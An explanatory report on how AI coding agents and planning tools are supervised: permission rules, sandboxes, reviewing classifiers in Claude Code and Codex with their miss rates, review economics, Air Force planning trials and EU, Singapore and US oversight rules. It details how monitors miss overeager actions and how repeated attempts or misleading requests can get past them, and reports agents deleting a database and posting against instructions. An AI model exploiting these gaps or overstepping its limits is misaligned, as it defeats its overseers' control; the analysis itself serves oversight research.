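Because checking an agent against its plan is so difficult, developers mostly restrict what it can do, whatever the plan says. The five main kinds of limit have rough equivalents at the depot:

| Limit | At the depot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | The driver must phone before taking the C road | The driver may reach C by a road that the rule doesn't name |
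| Isolation | A locked gate closes the C road | The truck can still waste its fuel on the A road |
| Hard prohibition | Nobody on the shift may authorise a trip to C | The ban also applies when C has an emergency |
| Check by a second model | A colleague reviews each trip before departure | The colleague can misjudge a trip |
| Interruption | The dispatcher recalls the truck | The fuel already used is gone |

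Permission rules in coding agents match the text of a command. A user might allow the command that runs the tests, require the agent to ask before pushing code to a shared server, and block a particular deletion command. The rules are predictable but easy to make too broad. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version allowed every shell command, and that another 43% allowed any code in programming languages such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive, because an agent can write a Python script that does practically anything.

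Isolation limits what a command can do, however the command is worded. In a sandbox, the operating system stops a program from writing outside certain folders or reaching the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the boundary around Codex, the company's coding agent, also applies to every program the agent starts. The drawback is that a task that needs the network can't run until somebody allows access.

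A hard prohibition holds even if the user or the agent later wants an exception. In Claude Code, a deny rule applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission requests. Telling the agent "don't push" in the conversation is weaker. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode treats this instruction as a reason to block, but rereads it from the conversation at each check. The instruction can therefore be lost when the software condenses older messages in a long conversation. The documentation recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee. Even a deny rule can fail if the agent runs a command in a form that the rule doesn't match.

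### How auto mode reviews an action

According to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic launched auto mode, which automatically reviews Claude Code's actions, on 24 March 2026. It was then a research preview, and Anthropic's launch announcement, also titled *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. It is the default on every subscription plan in recent versions.

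Each proposed action goes through a fixed series of checks, and with some exceptions the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. Claude Code looks for a matching permission rule. On entering auto mode, it suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary programs.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working directory, apart from certain protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, the reviewing model.
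4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the user's standing instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue that a deletion is safe because the user "implicitly" agreed to it. It also removes what the agent has read, so hostile instructions on a web page don't reach the classifier directly. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about suspicious passages.

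Because of this selection, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, but the classifier then did worse at recognising actions that went beyond the request. When given only the actions, it missed the fewest of these but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

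The classifier compares an action with a list of forbidden categories, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user has authorised. The user's consent has to be specific. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because a force-push overwrites the history of a particular branch and the user hasn't named one. Some actions are blocked even with specific consent. For example, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This ban works only if the classifier recognises the action, whereas a locked-down network can block the transfer without recognising it.

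None of these checks tests whether an action is the next step of the approved plan. If the plan was to fix the login page and the agent also rewrites the payment page, the payment page edits stay inside the working directory and never reach the classifier. The user can find them afterwards if she reads the record of changes as well as the plan.

Approving a plan can reduce a user's control over the next stage. On the approval screen, she can have the system carry out the plan in auto mode, choose to approve each edit, or continue planning. If she started the session with the option to skip permissions, the auto-mode choice instead turns off further prompts. She can therefore accept the plan and set how closely its execution will be checked with a single keystroke, and after studying the plan, she may not give the second decision much thought.

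### Error rates and repeated blocks

Before launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The classifier first runs a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict and is biased towards blocking. It then reviews only the flagged actions a second time, with written reasoning.

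| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If all 10,000 ordinary actions were harmless, the filter alone would have blocked 850 of them, and the two stages together would have blocked 40. Without the second stage, the interruptions would probably drive users away. But the second stage also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, which raises the misses in the middle column from about 3 in 52 to about 9. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The test used an older model than the current default classifier, so these figures describe the system as launched.

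In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but no version improved more than it made worse. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. It made the mode the default in August, after the experiment with paid testers.

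Claude Code also goes back to asking the user after auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Harmless work should almost never trigger this by chance. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million, and twenty in total would take around 5,000 actions. According to the documentation, the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, though an agent that keeps trying to get round a block would produce the same pattern.

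The limit gives less protection against dangerous actions. Suppose an agent makes three different attempts at something it shouldn't do, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks all three is 0.83³, or 57%, so in 43% of cases at least one attempt succeeds before the user hears of it. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to judge similar commands alike. But counting blocks can't help with an action that the classifier never blocks.

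When Claude Code runs unattended, it has no one to ask about a blocked action. At launch, it ended an unattended run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. Anthropic now says that the agent keeps working, though the blocked action doesn't run. This helps if a misconfigured classifier blocks actions during an overnight job, but it also lets an agent that has already been blocked twenty times keep trying other approaches until morning.

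### Codex puts the boundary first

In Codex, the sandbox determines what the agent can reach, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask for permission. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default edit files and run commands in the current workspace without asking, but it has no network access and can't write elsewhere. A few sensitive folders inside the workspace, such as the one that stores the change history, are read-only.

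OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese edition of the current guide, describes three modes for Codex. In "ask for approval", the user decides whether the agent may act outside its sandbox. In "approve for me", which uses Auto-review, a separate agent decides, but the sandbox stays the same size. "Full access" removes both the sandbox boundary and the approval requests. Codex used to have a stricter policy, "untrusted", under which it asked before running any command outside a trusted set. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed this policy, and that the most cautious remaining set-up combines a read-only sandbox with on-request approval.

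OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that differs from Claude Code's in several ways:

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and work outside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and instructions, and the agent's actions | The user's messages, and the agent's visible messages, actions and results |
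| If the review fails | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |
| After repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session bring back manual approval | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews end the agent's turn |

Codex's reviewer can tell where the name "job abc123" came from, because it receives the results of earlier actions and can look things up itself. It is also more exposed to hostile text in those results. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, compared with 83% for Anthropic's classifier. These figures don't settle which design is better, because OpenAI's cases were artificial and Anthropic's were real.

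In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. So the user would have faced 3 questions instead of 720.

Auto-review never examines the 9,280 actions, so it can't detect when the agent has abandoned the plan inside its own workspace. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there, or could write a request that looks innocent. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

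### Three cases

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database. Dhanorkar and colleagues list the case among the irreversible errors that affect systems in real use. The case mainly illustrates the value of isolation, because an agent that works on a copy and has no access to the live database can't delete it, however badly it misunderstands the task. A second model might have stopped the command, but only if it had judged the command correctly at that moment.

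OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a model built for long tasks had posted publicly, against its instructions. Unlike a hard prohibition, the instructions left the model able to post. If the software had blocked outgoing posts, or held them until a person approved them, the decision wouldn't have been left to the model. Interrupting the model after it posts is of little use, because other people may copy the post before anyone withdraws it.

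In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The safeguard here was withholding the model, which a company can do before any user has a plan to approve. The model's own reliability still matters when a classifier reviews its actions. If the classifier misses 17% of out-of-scope actions, a model that attempts one such action in every 10,000 gets one past it about every 59,000 actions. At ten in every 10,000, this happens about every 5,900 actions.

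## What is gained and lost by supervising less?

A person could look at every action that a classifier lets through, but that attention has to be worth what it costs. A simple test compares the two. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, h the chance that a reviewer stops a harmful action, L the loss it would cause, and c the cost of the review. Reviewing the action pays if

p × h × L > c.

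Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action causes a $10,000 loss, and a review takes a developer one minute at $90 an hour. The expected loss is then $10 per action and a review costs $1.50, so reviewing saves money if the developer stops more than 15% of harmful actions. The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

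| Who reviews | Harmful actions stopped | Value of a review | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person early in the session | 17% | $1.70 | $0.20 |
| A person after 50 or more requests | 5% | $0.50 | −$1.00 |
| A person behind a classifier that has stopped 89% | 5% of the remainder | $0.06 | −$1.44 |

In the last row, a one-minute review would pay for itself only if the loss were more than about $270,000.

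These prices are invented, and different prices would change the results. A ten-second glance costs 25 cents, so it pays even if it catches only 5% of harmful actions. A careful five-minute reading costs $7.50 and pays only if it catches three quarters of them. The test also ignores harmless actions that a reviewer stops by mistake. Still, it shows that reviewers should spend more time on actions that could do more damage. If a command could destroy a customer database worth $1 million, a minute of review is worth $50 even when the reviewer is tired.

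### What the test leaves out

The test uses averages, which are a poor guide to losses too large for anyone to absorb. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million both have an average loss of $10. A small company could survive losing $10,000 many times, but losing $10 million once might close it.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the company's customers would bear $9,000 of the $10,000 loss. A developer who counts only the company's $1,000 share values an early review at 17 cents and skips it, although it is worth $1.70 to the company and its customers combined.

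Accountability doesn't fit into the formula. If the truck serves A and C, people in B may want to know who decided that, and a dispatcher who approved the plan can answer them. Her approval has some value even if she rarely catches errors, but it can also make her answerable for mistakes she had little chance of noticing.

The test also treats each review separately, although people learn from reviewing. A developer who reads the agent's commands in her first week learns where it tends to go wrong. She can then write better instructions, which lowers p, and she knows what to look for, which raises h. Her early reviews may be worth much more than $1.70 each.

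Some users already review more closely where these omissions matter most. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Claude Code's automatic review for most of their work. An engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each action himself when a session touches live infrastructure, and an engineer at Nuro does the same when the agent comments on a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health has set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they aren't a fair sample of its users, but it had little reason to invent cases where people switch the feature off.

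### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how supervision of Claude Code differs with users' experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning the agent asked for no permissions. The share was over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn takes about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they learn. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

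That is plausible, but the figures don't show that the second method is better. Some of the increase may be almost automatic, because a user who sees every request can redirect the agent by refusing one, while a user with auto-approval has to interrupt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. And if their turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of turns is slightly fewer interruptions per action than a beginner's 5%.

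The comparison also may not show individual users changing their habits. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the results came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have used auto-approval from the start, while more cautious users may have stopped or run fewer sessions.

The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Users made another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't separate those from advice about style. If the 32% also held for experienced users, they would be supplying context or corrections in about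 3% of turns.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened on harder tasks. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. The frequent questions are encouraging because an agent's question comes before a mistake, while an interruption often comes after it. However, the counts don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, and in the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, agents failed to ask about many gaps. Claude also classified the reasons itself, because Anthropic's privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

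Newer figures show approvals declining further. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share of users who had written rules to allow such commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Automatic review became the default in August, and according to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. None of these figures measures whether people still step in when they should.

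### What the time buys

The nine-fold increase is partly automatic, because removing permission requests removes interruptions. Companies care more about whether they get more work done. Anthropic reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), but it doesn't explain how it got this figure.

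The obvious problem is self-selection. Suppose that, in either mode, keen developers submit 10 pull requests a month and the others submit 8. If all the keen developers and none of the others choose auto mode, its users will submit 25% more pull requests even though the mode has no effect. Pull requests also vary in size and quality, so 25% more of them may not mean 25% more useful software.

In August, new sessions on Team plans began defaulting to auto mode, while on Enterprise plans it stayed optional at first. Anthropic could check whether output then grew faster on the Team plans. This would be a better comparison than one between enthusiasts and everyone else, but it still wouldn't be a proper experiment, because the two kinds of company differ.

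Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent and the software around it were also improving then. People probably intervened less because the agent succeeded more often, so the figures don't show that intervening less makes an agent more successful.

The case for supervising less is strongest when work would otherwise have to wait. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left an engineer three pull requests to read in the morning. If it had stopped at 10:05 to ask permission, the loss would have been a night of work rather than $1.50. The agent could measure its own progress because its research task had a clear numerical score. Without such a score, an overnight agent could spend seven hours making things worse.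 A person also still reviewed the finished code.

### The Air Force tests its planners

Military planning allows a more direct comparison of plans made by people and machines. In 2025, the US Air Force ran three short experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). People have often cited the last two, especially the third, as evidence that software plans better than officers do.

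In the summer, DASH 2 dealt with one narrow decision, picking the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and one military team watched crews work unaided, then had two weeks to build tools for them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people working alone, with accuracy "on par" with theirs. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a more cautious account from a general involved in the programme. He said that people had written three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the software's were viable. Its errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather.

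These speeds leave out the time needed to check the plans. If an officer spends two minutes on each of the ten, the check takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write their three. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to read one tool's output. An officer would have to let the software rank the options and then look at only the top few, so the ranking would be the decision that most needs checking.

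DASH 3, in September, asked for complete courses of action, such as how to move aircraft from a damaged base or protect a drifting ship. The results look much more decisive:

| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool only) |

Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, doesn't identify the judges. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither account mentions whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software, and the Air Force was assessing a programme that it runs and wants to expand.

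The table also compares the best tool with typical people. Picking the best of several tools inflates its score. If seven tools all had a true rate of 85% and each wrote 30 plans, the luckiest would score about 93% on average. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing documents so that its software could process them.

By contrast, the organisers gave the human participants unfamiliar problems from several branches of the armed forces, about 20 pages of new material, and unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. Participants had one hour, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% is therefore weak evidence of what trained staff achieve in their own field. But emergencies are often unfamiliar too, and the tools'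 ability to retain all 20 pages is a real advantage in those situations.

The experiment included weather only as events that staff scripted by hand, such as closing an airfield, so the kind of error the general described after DASH 2 may have had fewer chances to appear. The programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, also told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan units can carry out.

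If the 97% figure is right and errors are independent, an officer who receives ten plans has a 74% chance that all of them are sound, so about one batch in four contains a bad plan. At the 70% validity that one DASH 2 tool reached before a correction, nearly every batch would contain one. Neither DASH report states how often officers notice the bad plans, which is what matters for supervision. The experiments are decent evidence that such software can quickly give planners a useful first draft, as one participant described it, but they don't show that anyone could safely stop reading the drafts.

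Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that a further sprint, which ended by September 2026, tested a joint Air Force and Space Force crew and a new way of buying the software.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed research and product marketing, identified 14 values that agents might serve or harm, such as safety, privacy and efficiency, and asked how more autonomy would affect each. They found that the risks grow as people cede control, and they saw no clear benefit from ceding all of it. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

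The argument is sound where errors compound or an agent can get around its limits. If an agent can write any program, its developers can't list in advance everything it might do. But the analysis is a reasoned review and doesn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

Usage data can't easily fill that gap. For its February study, Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million actions by customers' agents on 1-to-10 scales for risk and autonomy. Routine monitoring of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. People presumably give agents the most freedom where little can go wrong, so these scores don't contradict Mitchell and colleagues' claim, which is about what happens when the same task gets less human control.

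They also leave unclear which agents they would rule out. Their table of levels puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top, which includes today's coding agents. Their definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt an agent confined to a sandbox. The definition makes more sense as the test, because whether an agent is ruled out then depends on the boundary around it. A company could satisfy the table by adding an approval button, but people who click such buttons miss most dangerous commands.

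In 1980, US computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the error. Those people had independent evidence and enough time to use it, while a developer who sees one line of a command has neither. The 1980 case therefore supports keeping people in decisions where they can check the facts for themselves.

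Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. It expects such rules to create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits" and would rather focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company sells the agents that such rules would slow down, but its objection fits the evidence. In the cost test, most approvals of routine actions lose money, and having too many to review makes reviewers worse at the few that matter.

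The February data also suggest that a narrower rule could work, in which a person reviews only irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a client. Just 0.8% of the customers' actions appeared irreversible, so the reviewer could spend several minutes on each. Somebody would still have to identify these actions beforehand, and Claude's classification of them may contain errors.

Monitoring, the alternative Anthropic proposes, has much less evidence behind it. Anthropic's own figures show that users interrupt, but not whether they do so in time. Anthropic also notes that people can test software before releasing it, and that supervision may develop differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Yet in October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, not only the coding agent, and many users of those apps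 will have no test suite for detecting errors.

### Who will still know how to step in?

Monitoring also requires people who can recognise a fault and take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why automation tends to erode that ability. Bainbridge was writing about operators who watched automatic controls in factories and power stations.

She first argues that skills fade when people don't use them, and that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. An operator who has only watched for years is therefore out of practice, yet has to take over just when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

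Watching is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. The longest turns in Claude Code, about one in 1,000, lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, not counting agents that run all night.

Experienced users interrupted more often, which suggests they were supervising more actively. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bainbridge, because those users had at most five months with the tool, and many had probably learned to program without it. In 1983 she reported a similar worry, that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. Developers who start today may not have such skills. They also begin with automatic review switched on, so they may never go through the stage of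 approving individual actions that the February study found among beginners.

The evidence for long-term skill loss is weaker than the argument for it. The meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning discuss found that people did worse after a breakdown when they had relied on more automation, but it didn't track how skills fade over years. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that Bainbridge's problems persisted, but it drew on published cases and so couldn't establish how widespread they were. The poor human results in DASH 3 show how people perform on problems they haven't practised, not whether they forget what they once knew.

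If Bainbridge is right, people need to do some of the work themselves to keep their skills, and asking them to approve more actions won't help. She observed that operators who had to keep a log could write down the numbers without noticing what they were, and clicking "approve" requires even less thought. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. The dispatcher could plan the trips by hand one day a month. If she picked A with B instead of A with C, she would lose 1 point of value that day, but she would still know the roads when the computer failed. Bainbridge added that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

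### High automation with high control

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats human control and automation as separate dimensions. It rejects the implication of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder that a person must give up control to gain automation. Shneiderman argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both, especially for complex tasks that nobody fully understands. For example, a surgical robot lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places.

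He allows exceptions in both directions. An airbag has to act before anyone could approve it, and a person learning the piano doesn't want a machine to play it for her. He warns against too much automation, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so confident in an automatic system that they left it out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. He also warns against too much human control, as in a car that a drunk driver can start because it has no ignition lock connected to a breathalyser.

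In the depot example, the planner's share of the work and the dispatcher's control can increase together. When the planner calculates that insisting on B would lower the day's value by 1, it does more of the work than a planner that only prints a route, and the dispatcher has more control because she knows how much value her order would lose. The same was true for NASA's rover operators when they had MAPGEN place a few goals at a time.

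In other experiments, neither the controls in *Plan-Then-Execute* nor AMBIPOM's extra editing tools clearly improved people's results, so adding controls isn't enough. Shneiderman is right that human control and automation are compatible, but combining them takes a design that gives people useful decisions to make and the information to make them.

Limited attention still forces a trade-off that his diagram doesn't show. Nuro's engineer often has three or four sessions running at once and can't read every command. He can choose the score that the agents try to improve, forbid the most dangerous commands and read the finished code. This gives him a good deal of control over what his company ends up using, but very little over what the agents do when he isn't watching.

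## What human control do laws and military rules require?

Nuro's engineer can decide for himself how closely to watch his agents, but in some fields the law restricts that choice or soon will. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and most of its detailed duties apply to uses it classes as "high-risk". Annex III of the Act lists many of these uses, including setting priorities for dispatching ambulances, fire engines and police. Coding agents aren't on the list, no matter how much they do without human involvement.

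### Five abilities in an ambulance control room

Suppose three callers need an ambulance and only one ambulance is free. The first caller has chest pain, the second has had a fall, and the third has a child with a fever. A system ranks the calls in that order, and each job takes 30 minutes.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). Its fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

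Under clause (a), the controller must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for faults. Some of the worst faults are hard to see. If the system ranks a heart attack sixtieth and controllers re-check only the top ten calls, nobody may notice until the patient's family rings again. The ambulance service could catch such errors by checking a sample of low-ranked calls, but the clause doesn't specify a method.

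Clause (b) requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. In the currency experiment described earlier, most participants didn't fix the plan even though a tutorial had explained the rule that made it fail.

Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this clause because it makes the provider, the company that supplies the system, responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The bias also depends on the system's design and the conditions of its use, and they argue that a focus on providers doesn't adequately address these causes. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the training material mentions automation bias, but it is much harder to show that a controller relied too much on the system at 3 a.m., because accepting its ranking is usually the right decision.

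Clause (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "0.8" next to the chest pain call, a controller might read it as the probability of a heart attack, when it is the system's confidence that the call belongs in the top category.

Clause (d) lets the controller ignore, override or reverse the system's output, or not use the system at all. In the example, the callers wait 0, 30 and 60 minutes. If the controller moves the child to the front, the caller with chest pain waits 30 minutes and the one who fell waits 60. The clause requires only that she can make this change, but a good screen would also show her the delays before she confirms it, just as the depot's planner can show the dispatcher the effects of an instruction.

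Clause (e) requires a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. For a ranking system, a safe state has to keep the waiting calls on the screen and let staff rank them by hand.

### The power to intervene without a duty to approve

All five clauses describe what people must be able to do. None of them makes the system wait for a person:

| Intervention point | In the control room | What Article 14 gives the overseer |
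|---|---|---|
| Goal | Decide what counts as urgent | Nothing directly |
| Constraints and preferences | Always put unconscious patients first | Nothing directly |
| During the search | Steer the ranking as it takes shape | Nothing directly |
| Plan approval | Accept or reject the ranking | The power to override it, but the system need not wait |
| Action approval | Accept or reject each dispatch | The same power, and again the system need not wait |
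| Interruption | Stop the system | The power to stop it in a safe state |

Read literally, the article allows a system to send ambulances by itself while a controller watches, which would put her on the loop. But the article also requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, so a regulator could argue that dispatch without prior approval is too risky. The article has no scale for level of autonomy, and the Act includes nothing like the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose.

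The lawmakers did require approval in one case. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces on camera, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

The provider decides which oversight measures to build into the system and which to leave to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The ambulance service's decisions may matter more than the provider's. The provider can supply an override button, but the service decides whether a controller has two minutes or ten seconds for each call, and whether she has to justify herself to a manager every time she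 disagrees with the ranking.

The provider and the service mostly decide what counts as urgent before the controller's shift begins, when the provider trains the system and the service chooses its settings. Other parts of the Act, which cover risk management and data, regulate these decisions to some extent. But the controller, whom Article 14 protects as an overseer, may have no say in them.

### Later dates and unfinished guidance

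These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The dispatch system is a stand-alone system under Annex III, so its provider has 16 more months to comply. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none of them are in Article 14.

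The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has also published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems and on transparency. The classification guidelines matter for oversight because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that don't pose a significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. A program that only files finished call records might qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the callers almost certainly wouldn't.

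More detail should come from technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission accepts such a standard and publishes its reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want standards to refer to current research on automation bias. That could make "remain aware" testable, for example by counting how many planted errors trained controllers find.

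### Singapore's approval checkpoints

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary guide for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to define checkpoints where an agent must wait for a person's approval. It also advises them to limit what an agent can access, keep named people accountable, add technical controls and inform users.

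The framework suggests several grounds for a checkpoint, and they translate easily to the relief depot:

| Ground for a checkpoint | At the depot |
|---|---|
| The action has high stakes | The plan leaves a clinic without insulin |
| The action is irreversible | The truck is about to use its last fuel |
| The agent's behaviour is unusual | The planned route is twice as long as normal |
| The user has set a limit | The agent wants to spend more than $200 on fuel |

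The organisation can write the rule for most of these checkpoints in advance. A rule for unusual behaviour is harder to write because somebody has to define "normal" first. In a flood, for example, a route twice as long may be the only sensible one. The agent should still ask, since the dispatcher can approve the detour in a few seconds.

The framework also recommends short approval requests that give the context, training for the people who answer them, and regular audits of whether their oversight works. This advice fits the experiments on approval, but organisations can ignore it without a penalty. The framework also lets each organisation decide which of its actions have high stakes. If a company set its threshold just above its usual transactions, almost none of them would need approval.

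### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main U.S. rule for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

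The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hour and the kind of target, then release a weapon that finds individual targets by itself. Leaving the word undefined lets the department set different requirements for a missile that has seconds to intercept another missile and for a drone that circles a town for hours. It also makes violations hard to prove, because the directive sets no minimum level of judgment.

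The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A system is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't, so a weapon set to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous even though a person chose the model.

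Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must also complete an attack within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If a weapon can't stay within these limits, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before exceeding them. In AI planning, such limits are called constraints.

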